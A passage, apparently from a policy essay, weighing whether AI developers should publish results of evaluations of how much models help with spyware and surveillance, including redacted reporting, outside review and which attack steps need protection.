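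Secrecy also has drawbacks. Anterola and colleagues argue that developers' reliance on private tests makes it hard for outsiders to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold. An NGO can't use unpublished results to decide whether to replace its staff's phones. Anthropic's Risk Reports are a partial precedent, since the company publishes them with sensitive details removed and aims to submit them to outside review. For an evaluation of spyware, reviewers could check the full evidence while the public saw only the type of user, the time and cost saved, and the uncertainty. Any security flaws would be reported to the phone maker first.

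Summary results could still help some attackers. An established spyware vendor would learn little from a figure for average time saved, because it can test models itself. But a government new to AI surveillance might use a public ranking of models by how well they identify protest organisers to choose what to buy. Publishing a range of results without naming the models would be safer, but it would put less pressure on any particular developer.

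The risk of publishing results also depends on which step of an attack they cover. Results on phone exploits need the most protection, because a single technical detail can be valuable to attackers. Estimates of how many working days past campaigns took without AI are much safer to publish.
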